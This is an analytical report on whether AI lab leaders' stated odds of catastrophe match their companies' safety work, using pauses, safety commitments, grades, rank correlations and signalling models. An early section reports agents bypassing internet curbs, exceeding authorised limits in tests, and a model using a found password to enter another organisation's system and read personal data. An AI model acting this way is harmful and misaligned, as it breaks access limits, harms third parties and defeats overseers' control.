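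OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The company said it would restart only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

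A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This looks like the more expensive decision, since the model was close to going on sale. But Gray Swan's tracker now includes a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have lost only the time it took to prepare the next version.

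Anthropic's largest known delay came before training began. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month because it wanted stronger protection against theft of its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text.

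Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. Four of its models had got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, and used it to take control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. The company said it found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

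Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It isn't clear how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

Google and xAI are harder to assess because neither has to announce a pause, so either could have held back a model without outsiders knowing. Google DeepMind delayed models before Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, though not necessarily out of caution. Musk endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down, saying "Dario is right", and xAI has since reached Grok 4.7.

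#### What a month's delay might cost

Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The cost could be large, because the company earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $5.6 billion a month.

If the delayed model would have raised sales by 5%, a month's delay would put off about $280 million of revenue. That is more than twice the cost of employing the 119 safety staff in Olson's count for a year, at $1 million each. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real loss could be far smaller, but even a tenth of the $280 million would pay for 28 more researchers for a year.

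### Whether the pauses track the odds

OpenAI announced the most pauses, though Altman has never given a number for the odds of catastrophe. Zuckerberg, who ranks last in stated odds, delayed a model, and no such delay is known at Musk's company. If stated odds drove these decisions, we would expect Amodei's and Musk's companies to have held back the most.

Most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed an incident, which is a more obvious explanation for them than their leaders' stated odds of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers creates legal trouble and bad publicity, and it might break in again the next day. Even someone who thought human extinction was impossible would stop the training run until the engineers understood what had happened.

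The number of pauses also depends on how hard a company looks for problems. A lab that runs many hacking tests and reads the logs carefully will find more problems to pause over than one that does neither. Its models may also be better at breaking out. A lab with a weaker model and little testing could go all year without an incident, and so without a pause, and would look reckless on this measure even if its products were doing less damage.

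A better test would compare companies that faced a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, since models from both got into real systems during hacking tests. Both companies responded by pausing some reinforcement learning for a matter of weeks, even though their leaders' public statements about the odds of catastrophe are quite different. But this is only one pair of cases, and the incidents differed in scale and cause.

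Anthropic's pre-training delay seems the decision most likely to have been motivated by fear of catastrophe, because the company doesn't seem to have been reacting to a theft. But protecting a model from theft makes commercial sense too. Meta's delay might also have been precautionary, but Zuckerberg's brief explanation leaves unclear whether the worry was about catastrophe or about something like hacking and fraud.

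General calls to slow down are weaker evidence than the pauses. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay, and Altman suggested that OpenAI might postpone selling shares to the public to focus on safety. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that launches continued. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, nine days after Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI and Google launched products the same week.

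Amodei's essay asked companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Haiku 5.5 isn't much of a contradiction, because its selling point is that it costs about 75% less to run than the previous Haiku, and a cheaper small model needn't affect that rate. Anthropic's plans for its strongest models are harder to reconcile with the essay. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

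### Promises to pause

The companies had also promised in writing to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened those promises, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

| Company | Earlier promise | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind the model's abilities (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
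| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put further development or release on hold; a later version said only that it "may" | No commitment to pause (2026) |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level and don't release at the "High" level | Develop or release "with mitigations" (2026) |
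| xAI | Shut down the relevant system until it has a more targeted response (2025) | The same |

The table can be used to compare a company with itself over time, which avoids many of the problems of comparing five different businesses. Amodei's stated odds didn't fall between October 2023, shortly after Anthropic made its promise, and September 2025, a few months before it dropped the promise. So a change in his view of the danger doesn't explain the change in policy.

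Anthropic says that the risk depends on what several developers do, and that stopping alone could make things worse. In effect, the company is arguing that pausing alone would remove only a small fraction of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could coherently hold this position, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, and we can't tell from the text of the policy which reason mattered more.

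Reviewers worried that if every company reasoned this way, each could relax its safeguards because another had, and the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

Despite their weaker promises, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 without waiting for rivals to join them. Those pauses lasted weeks, but a promise to stop until a dangerous model is safe could have required a pause of years.

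xAI's promise is still in place, but it may not bind the company to much. The reviewers found that nothing in its framework connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about releasing a model, and that it doesn't say who would make that decision.

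## Whether stated odds and safety effort line up

Across the five companies, higher stated odds of catastrophe go with slightly better safety grades, but the link is so weak that swapping Amodei and Musk at the top of the list removes it. We therefore have low confidence that any general link exists. It is fairly clear that Musk's company, xAI, doesn't fit one, because it ranks last in staff estimates, paper counts and the latest grades.

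### Comparing two orders

Only two of the leaders have given a percentage, so we can't plot odds against spending and fit a line. But we can rank the companies on both and compare the rankings. A rank correlation measures how closely they match on a scale from -1 to 1, where a value close to 0 means that knowing one ranking wouldn't help you guess the other.

The usual method, which SPSS Tutorials describes, is to rank the scores, give tied items the average of the places they share, and calculate an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Altman and Hassabis tie for third and fourth place on stated odds, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get a rank of 3.5.

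With five companies, the average rank is 3. For each company, we subtract 3 from both of its ranks and multiply the two results. The product is positive if the company is on the same side of the average in both rankings, and negative if it is on opposite sides.

| Company | Rank on stated odds | Rank on Summer 2026 score | Odds rank minus 3 | Score rank minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
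| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | -2 | -2 | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 | -1 | 2 | -2 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 3.5. The squares of the fourth column add up to 9.5 and those of the fifth to 10. Dividing by the square root of those two totals multiplied together puts the answer on the scale from -1 to 1:

ρ = 3.5 / √(9.5 × 10) ≈ 0.36

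This coefficient and the others below are this report's own calculations from scores published by the Future of Life Institute. Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n³ − n), where *D* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. It gives 0.375 here, which is slightly too high because the shortcut is exact only when no companies tie.

The same calculation on the Winter 2025 scores gives about 0.67, because xAI was then fourth and Meta fifth.

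Only 0.07 points separated xAI and Meta, and that gap could have come from what their leaders said rather than what the companies did. With equal weights, the difference between an A+ and an F on the indicator for leaders' public warnings would be worth just over 0.07 points in the overall score. Musk has long given such warnings, while the Institute describes Zuckerberg and his former chief scientist LeCun as offering the strongest counter-narrative among the major companies. Musk's warnings alone could therefore have put xAI ahead of Meta and nearly doubled the coefficient.

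The summer coefficient doesn't have this problem. The smallest gap between neighbouring companies was 0.27 points, far more than one indicator could account for.

### How easily the coefficient moves

Each row below changes one thing about the Summer 2026 comparison.

| Change | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Leave out xAI | 0.95 |
| Leave out Anthropic | -0.32 |
| Leave out Meta | 0.32 |
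| Rank Musk above Amodei | -0.05 |
| Use Pichai's words for Google, putting it third on its own | 0.30 |
| Add the French company Mistral, ranked last on stated odds | 0.64 |
| Use only the grades for existential safety | 0.41 |

xAI belongs in the comparison because it is the fairest test of the argument. Musk controls his company's budget more firmly than any of the other leaders except perhaps Zuckerberg. There are reasons to treat xAI as an exception, since it is now a division of a rocket company and didn't answer the summer survey, and dropping it would leave an almost perfect link among the other four companies. But that would mean removing the fairest test because the argument failed it.

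The positive link depends on Anthropic, which has both the highest stated odds and the best grade. Without Anthropic, the coefficient is negative. Among the other four companies, the one whose leader states the highest odds has the lowest grade.

Ranking Musk above Amodei, which a comparison on extinction alone might well justify, makes the coefficient almost exactly zero.

The choice of companies can also strengthen the link. Mistral got a failing grade and came last of the nine companies in the Institute's index. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics", so there is good reason to rank him below Zuckerberg. Adding Mistral raises the coefficient to 0.64. The Chinese companies in the index would be much harder to add, because the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud hardly ever discuss these risks.

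### What five cases can establish

Even a coefficient of 0.9 would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses a worked example that also has five cases. Five grades can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and if grades were unrelated to stated odds, each order would be equally likely.

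Only one of the 120 orders matches the first order perfectly, and only one reverses it perfectly, so the chance of either is 2/120, or about 0.017. Four more orders give a coefficient of 0.9, and four give -0.9, so the chance of a result at least that extreme is 10/120, or about 0.083. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce something at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With five companies and no ties, only a perfect match or reversal meets that standard, so Crafton Hills College's *Critical Values for Spearman’s Rank-Order Correlation Coefficient* requires a coefficient of 1.000.

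Because Altman and Hassabis are tied, no order of the grades can match the tie exactly, and the highest possible coefficient is 0.97. Only 4 of the 120 possible orders give 0.97 or -0.97, so one of these values would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which would pass the significance test. The next highest value, 0.87, would not pass.

The actual results fall well short of this standard. If we shuffled the summer grades at random among the five companies, 38 of the 120 possible orders (32%) would give a coefficient at least as high as the actual 0.36. For the winter grades, 16 orders (13%) would give a coefficient at least as high as the actual 0.67.

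How much more companies would help depends on which result we believe. A coefficient of 0.67 would be significant with ten companies, where Crafton Hills College gives a threshold of 0.648, but 0.36 would fall well short even with 14, where the threshold is 0.538. There aren't 14 frontier labs whose leaders talk about the odds of catastrophe, so this kind of test may never settle the question.

The test is also too weak to rule out a link. If stated odds had a moderate influence on safety effort, a test of five companies would usually not detect it at the 5% level.

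### Staff counts and published research

Staff estimates and the summer grades both put xAI last and Google DeepMind behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but they differ on which company is first. Glass.ai's count in Mint gives Anthropic 119 safety staff, about 3.7% of its probable headcount in March 2026. An unsourced estimate gives OpenAI about 200, which would be about 4.4% of the roughly 4,500 total staff that Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported for that month.

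If these estimates are right, Anthropic, whose leader has stated the highest odds, has a smaller share of its staff working on safety than OpenAI, whose leader has never given a number. But a fairly small error could reverse this, because OpenAI's share would be lower than Anthropic's if it had fewer than about 167 safety staff instead of 200.

Nobody has published a count of Meta's safety staff, which makes the staff figures much less useful for testing a link between stated odds and safety effort. Zuckerberg ranks low on stated odds and Meta has a low grade, which is part of the evidence for a link. Without Meta, the staff estimates can be used only to compare Musk with three other leaders. They show that his company has by far the fewest safety staff, but not whether a dismissive leader spends less than a worried one. Computing power and money can't be compared at all, for lack of figures.

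Paper counts are available for all five companies. The order by paper count is the same as the order by grade, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI. Those two companies' leaders tie on stated odds, so the coefficient is again 0.36.

The paper count is one of the indicators behind the grades, and a company with many researchers will tend to do well on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent. It still shows that the link between stated odds and safety effort doesn't come only from the grades for policies and disclosure, which cost companies little.

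The share of each company's publications that concerns safety is much harder to use. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers only three of the companies, and two of their leaders state the same odds. Finke thinks the biggest fault of this measure is that it counts every publication equally, and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to staff time.

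### Whether effort moves when the odds do

Companies are hard to compare with one another because they differ in history, size and business model, but these change more slowly within a single company. If leaders' beliefs drive safety effort, a company's effort should rise and fall with its leader's level of concern.

Amodei's stated odds of catastrophe have hardly moved since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute again listed them as roughly 25% in 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic published more safety papers but withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. The Institute says leadership conviction and corporate commitment at Anthropic have "begun to move in opposite directions", with Amodei's warnings growing sharper as the company's commitments weakened.

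Its output relative to its size has probably fallen too. It published 20 papers in 2025 and had just under 2,000 employees that September, or about 10 papers per 1,000 employees. At the pace of early 2026 and with about 3,200 employees, it would publish about 6 per 1,000. This is a crude measure, because papers appear months after the work and new sales staff don't write any. Still, Amodei's stated odds gave no reason to expect a fall.

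At OpenAI, Altman's language has become calmer. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he was still warning of extinction in 2023. By 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". But OpenAI's safety papers rose from 2 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, then fell to 9 in 2025.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power in 2023, before Altman's tone softened, which better fits the idea that leaders' beliefs drive safety spending. But the team reportedly never got close to that share. Altman hasn't given a number for the odds of catastrophe, so his calmer tone might reflect better public relations advice or a wish to reassure Congress rather than a lower estimate.

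Musk told senators in September 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone, and by 2025 he put the chance at 20%. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller one that August, so for a while the company's safety effort rose along with Musk's stated odds. The Institute then found no evidence of further progress on existential safety. In 2026 Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against Altman that AI could kill us all, while xAI's overall score fell.

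That fall doesn't necessarily mean xAI cut its spending. The largest drops were in information sharing, from a C to a D, and in governance, from a D to an F. Its existential safety grade was an F, the lowest possible grade, both times.

Hassabis's position hardly changed while he ran Google DeepMind. The lab's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025 and then picked up in early 2026, so something other than his stated odds must have moved them, perhaps the number of projects that happened to finish each year. Kavukcuoglu replaced him in August 2026, which could eventually provide a better test because the lab is the same, but only if Kavukcuoglu says what he thinks the odds are.

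Meta comes closest to showing safety effort and talk of catastrophic risk rising together. The Institute found that the company had put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since its leadership changes in 2025. Meta added loss of control to its safety framework, and its overall score rose. But Wang has done most of the talking about the danger, and Zuckerberg, whose odds count here, has said little about it. The framework update also weakened Meta's promise to stop.

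None of the five therefore provides a clear case of a safety budget changing in response to a leader's odds. This isn't strong evidence against the idea that budgets follow odds, because the odds have changed so little. The evidence better supports the conclusion that safety effort can change a great deal while a leader's stated odds barely change.

### Other causes of a link

Suppose the positive link is real. It could still have arisen without any leader setting a safety budget according to the odds.

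#### Founders and hiring

Anthropic's history is the most obvious alternative explanation. Former OpenAI researchers, who cited concerns about governance when they left, founded the company in 2021, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. They wanted a lab that took safety more seriously, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have drawn some top engineers to it.

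The same reason would explain both the many safety researchers and the worried chief executive at a company like that. Its safety teams would probably survive even if Amodei changed his mind about the risk, because his co-founders and much of the staff would still want them. This explanation also involves belief, but hundreds of people share the belief, and some of them chose the company because of it.

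Founders who worry about AI risk don't always build companies that invest in safety. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Musk had been calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat since 2014, but xAI still didn't build a meaningful safety team. If founders' beliefs do affect a company's safety effort, they probably do so through the people it hires in its first few years.

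#### Age, size and the law

Older labs have had more time to set up safety teams, and larger ones can more easily spare people to write policies and answer surveys. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three with the best grades, each had about 3,000 employees or more in March 2026.

In their third calendar years, Anthropic published seven safety papers and xAI, which started in 2023, published none, so xAI's age doesn't explain the difference. The size of the parent company doesn't explain much either, since Meta is very large and its grade is a D+.

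The strength of a lab's models may matter more than its leaders' stated odds. A company whose model can find and exploit software flaws has to test for that, whatever its chief executive thinks about extinction. Finke calls the growth in OpenAI's share of safety publications expected and rational as its models become more powerful. On this view, the leading labs do more safety work because their models are more powerful.

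Legal requirements also push companies to do more on safety. The Institute notes that all five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Laws apply regardless of what a company's leaders believe, so they should narrow the differences between companies and make any effect of belief harder to see.

#### Revenue

Commercial pressure can weaken the link between leaders' stated odds of catastrophe and their companies' safety effort. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the labs' job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If safety kept the same fraction of the remaining openings, its share of all openings would fall by about a sixth at Anthropic and an eighth at OpenAI, even if neither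 company decided to neglect safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to face similar pressure, whatever their leaders have said about the odds of catastrophe. In February 2026, researchers resigned from both companies within a week of each other. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that it had become difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles really guided its actions (Scripps News).

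Revenue could also link stated odds to safety spending. A company that sells itself as the careful choice benefits from both a chief executive who talks about the dangers and a visible safety team, because each makes the other more convincing to customers. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, writes that people can reasonably accuse AI companies that issue warnings of marketing, shifting blame and trying to shape regulation to suit themselves, but he still thinks we should take the warnings seriously. If marketing were the full explanation, we would expect xAI to have built at least a small, well-publicised safety team to go with Musk's warnings.

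#### Staff who influence their leaders

Safety staff may also influence what a leader says about risk. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies are afraid their employees will conclude that the companies are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. A chief executive with hundreds of safety researchers would have a good reason to talk as if their work were urgent, while one with two or three would not face that pressure.

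Musk says alarming things even without staff pressure, so that pressure can't be the only reason leaders do. Staff pressure also doesn't explain Amodei's stated odds very well, because they stayed within the same range while Anthropic grew from fewer than 1,000 employees to nearly 2,000.

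## What a positive, absent or reversed link would say about sincerity

Audited safety budgets for all five companies would show whether higher stated odds go with more spending on safety. They wouldn't show whether the leaders believe those odds, because a person can believe in a danger and do little about it, or work hard on it for other reasons. Anyone who reads a leader's beliefs off a budget is assuming four things:

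- The leader means the number.
- The leader controls the budget.
- The leader wants to avert the disaster and will pay to do so.
- The leader thinks this company's spending lowers the risk.

If all four assumptions are true, companies whose leaders state high odds of catastrophe should spend heavily on safety. If a leader states high odds and the company spends little, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from the budget. Only one of the four, that the leader means the number, is about sincerity.

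### Testing the four assumptions

Amodei was warning about AI before he had a company to promote. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He didn't work in the technology industry then. In July 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team of two that was about to become three. This is good evidence that he thinks AI is dangerous, though it doesn't explain why he says 25% and not 15%.

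People who state odds of catastrophe may not be able to mean the number exactly. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares lab employees' percentages to late-night talk in a student dormitory, since nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to human extinction. But a vague number can still be honest. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's claim that humanity might be gone within five years, yet he likes Coxon's posts for revealing how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, treats the belief as sincere but wrong.

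Hassabis is the clearest case of a leader without full control of the budget, because Google's management decided how many chips his lab got. If the lab devoted a small share of its resources to safety, that may reflect Pichai's priorities more than Hassabis's.

According to Alexander, Amodei once led a faction at OpenAI that wanted more emphasis on safety, and it usually lost to a faction led by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Anyone who inferred Amodei's beliefs from OpenAI's budget in those years would have been wrong.

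He has little or no such excuse at Anthropic. The L.A. Times columnist Michael Hiltzik notes that the founders keep a majority of the votes until about three years after fewer than three of them remain. Outside shareholders therefore can't force them to cut safety research, though Anthropic's long contracts for computing power could still strain its budget if sales fell short.

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but the wish to avert catastrophe may still need testing. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry would like AI to replace humanity because they see it as the next step in evolution. He also named the desire to make a great deal of money as a motive.

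The more realistic worry is that a leader doesn't want to avert the disaster enough to pay for it, rather than that he wants humanity replaced, which none of the five has said. A smoker who says that cigarettes will probably kill him isn't lying, even if he keeps smoking. Musk has said that he has somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI turns out badly, and someone reconciled to a danger may well believe in it completely and spend very little on preventing it.

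Musk is also the best test case for whether a leader thinks safety spending works. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious as possible and try to understand the universe, because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. On this theory, training Grok to seek the truth is the safety programme. Musk could sincerely believe that xAI is doing a great deal to prevent extinction, while outsiders who look for alignment researchers and tests for dangerous abilities find almost none.

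### A simple model of the budget

A small model shows how much the other assumptions matter even if every leader is honest. Let *p* be the leader's odds of catastrophe if the company does no safety work, *f* the part of that risk in this company's hands, and *L* the loss if catastrophe happens. The company gives a share *s* of its resources to safety, which multiplies the risk in its hands by e^(−*as*), where *a* measures how effective the work is. Each unit of share costs *c*. The leader wants to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

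*pL*(1 − *f*) + *pLf* e^(−*as*) + *cs*

Here *pL*(1 − *f*) is the expected loss from everything the company can't influence, such as a rival's model. The middle term is the expected loss from the company's own part of the risk, and *cs* is the price of the safety work. The best share is the point where a little more safety work would cost exactly as much as the loss it prevents, so *pfLa* e^(−*as*) = *c*. Solving for *s* gives:

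*s* = ln(*pfLa* / *c*) / *a*

Suppose that *L* = 1000, *a* = 10 and *c* = 250, so that giving 6.9% of the company to safety halves the risk it controls. A leader who puts the odds of catastrophe at 25% but thinks the company controls only a fifth of the risk gets *pfLa* / *c* = 2, and should choose a safety share of 6.9%. A leader who puts the odds at 10% but thinks the company controls all of the risk gets 4, and should choose 13.9%. The less worried leader gives twice as large a share to safety, though both are sincere.

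Doubling either *p* or *f* adds 6.9 percentage points to the best share. The gap between Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% therefore changes the best share by only about 2.2 points if they agree about everything else. Going from controlling a fifth of the risk to controlling all of it adds about 16 points. A leader's opinion about *f* could easily matter more than their p(doom), but interviewers usually ask only about p(doom).

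The formula already allows for diminishing returns, and a shortage of suitable researchers could push a real safety share lower still.

The best share to spend on safety is zero whenever *p* × *f*, the leader's odds of catastrophe times the fraction of the risk the company controls, is 2.5% or less. So even a leader who puts the odds at 25% should spend nothing on safety if the company controls a tenth of the risk or less.

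In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses the same kind of curve to estimate what a whole society should spend. If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending could eliminate half of it, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%. In about a third of his 10 million simulations, which vary all the main assumptions, the best amount is zero, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

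Jones's results also show why a company's answer can differ so much from society's. US government agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Cutting the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point would therefore be worth $530 million for Anthropic's 5,300 employees and $34 trillion for some 340 million Americans. A leader who counts only the company's own people will use a far smaller *L* than one who counts everybody, and so will spend far less at the same odds.

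In the model, *p* is the risk before any safety work, but a leader who quotes a p(doom) has probably already counted that work. The leader who starts at 25% spends 6.9% on safety and is left with a risk of 22.5%, because most of the risk is outside the company's control. The leader who starts at 10% spends 13.9% and is left with 2.5%. If both tell an interviewer the risk they now expect, the leader who states one-ninth the risk spends twice the share on safety. In Jones's main case, spending also lowers the risk, from 1% to 0.67%.

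### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model from 1982, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and their interests differ to some degree. If the difference is small, the sender can credibly convey something rough, such as "high" or "low", but not an exact figure, which the sender would be tempted to distort. If the difference is large, the receiver should ignore the message.

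A leader's stated odds fit this description closely. When Amodei says 25%, we learn at most that he is in the "high" group and Zuckerberg isn't, and we should ignore the second digit.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies a related theory, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, to AI companies. In its simplest form, one player sees how a coin lands and sends one of two messages, and the other player has to guess the result. If both players win when the guess is right, they soon settle on a code. But if the sender wins whenever the receiver guesses heads, the receiver can no longer learn anything from the messages.

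Rosenstock argues that a company's statements of good intentions signal good intentions only if companies that make such statements reliably behave well. She also warns against assuming that the sender of a misleading signal wants to mislead. The five leaders' stated odds could therefore be uninformative even if none of them is lying.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a signal can be believable when words aren't. An employer can't tell from an interview who will be productive, but a degree may help. If a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $100,000, and getting one costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort but a weaker student $150,000, only the able student will get one. The degree then identifies able workers even if it teaches them nothing. Spence tells Big Think that the signal has to cost less for people who have the quality than for people who don't,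 so expense alone isn't enough.

An alignment researcher costs the same whoever pays the salary, but a leader who takes catastrophe seriously sees more benefit in hiring one. Suppose a safety programme costs $300 million and earns the company $100 million in goodwill. A leader who thinks it also prevents $400 million of harm expects to come out $200 million ahead, while one who privately thinks catastrophe is impossible expects to lose $200 million and won't fund it. But if the goodwill is worth $350 million, both leaders will fund the programme, and we can no longer tell from the spending which one believes the risk is real.

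CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds, which fit the labs' behaviour quite well.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A written promise to pause training |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Paying a safety team and supplying its chips every year |
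| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning it back | Interpretability research that also helps engineers fix the product |

A promise constrains a company only if breaking it does the company harm. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, and its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter, according to thezvi, so the promise was weaker evidence of sincerity than it seemed when the company made it. Yearly spending on people and chips is harder to reverse quietly, at least if someone publishes the figures.

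Individuals have sent much clearer signals than the companies. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Someone who thought the chance was tiny would have had little reason to risk the money, so his refusal is evidence of what he believes. It is only weak evidence of what Altman believes.

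### How far a budget should change our minds

Suppose we start with no idea whether a leader who states high odds is sincere, so we put the chance at 50%. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the probability of a company spending a lot on safety is 0.6 if its leader is sincere and 0.3 if not. The 0.6 isn't higher because a sincere leader may lack control or think that spending is useless. The 0.3 isn't zero because laws and customers require some safety work from every company.

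Suppose there are 100 sincere leaders and 100 insincere ones, and 60 of the sincere leaders and 30 of the insincere ones run companies that spend a lot on safety. High spending then raises the chance that a leader is sincere from 50% to 67%, or 60 out of 90. Among the companies that don't spend a lot, 40 have sincere leaders and 70 have insincere ones, so low spending reduces the chance from 50% to 36%, or 40 out of 110.

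These are moderate changes, and the starting point matters as much as the budget. If Amodei's warnings from 2013 persuade us to start at an 80% chance that he is sincere, high spending raises that to 89% and low spending lowers it to 70%. We would still think him probably sincere even if Anthropic's safety budget were very small.

### If higher odds go with more safety work

Sincere leaders would produce a positive link between stated odds and spending, but so would marketing. A company could use warnings to advertise how powerful its product is and a safety team to advertise that it handles the product carefully, whatever its leader believed.

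Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with record valuations have to be selling record-breaking technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end the species. He reasons that AI capable of wiping out civilisation would surely be able to handle work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors. Hiltzik argues in the L.A. Times that fears of a future apocalypse distract people from the harm AI does now, and that its promoters hope for this.

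Fudan University researchers apply the same reading to the safety work itself. They see Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude as part of a safety story that strengthens its market position, and note that the company was among the earliest frontier companies to work closely with the US military.

The best versions of the branding argument don't accuse anyone of lying. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour thinks the theory of a rogue superintelligence is confused, because researchers describe a model's regular behaviour as a "goal" and then treat that goal as something that could make the model act, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Serazio likewise thinks the warnings can be both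 real alarm and advertising, whether or not anyone intends the advertising.

So branding makes safety spending a worse test of sincerity, even if it doesn't replace sincerity. If safety work is good publicity, more of the insincere leaders will pay for it, and the share of them whose companies spend a lot rises from 0.3 to, say, 0.5. Sixty sincere and 50 insincere leaders now run companies that spend a lot. High spending therefore raises the probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to only 55%, and low spending lowers it to 44%. The gap between those two results is about 10 points, down from about 30.

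Alexander makes the best case that the leaders are sincere. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties, more than half put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. The leaders also gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Yann LeCun, who has a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, which would be surprising if expressing fear raised valuations.

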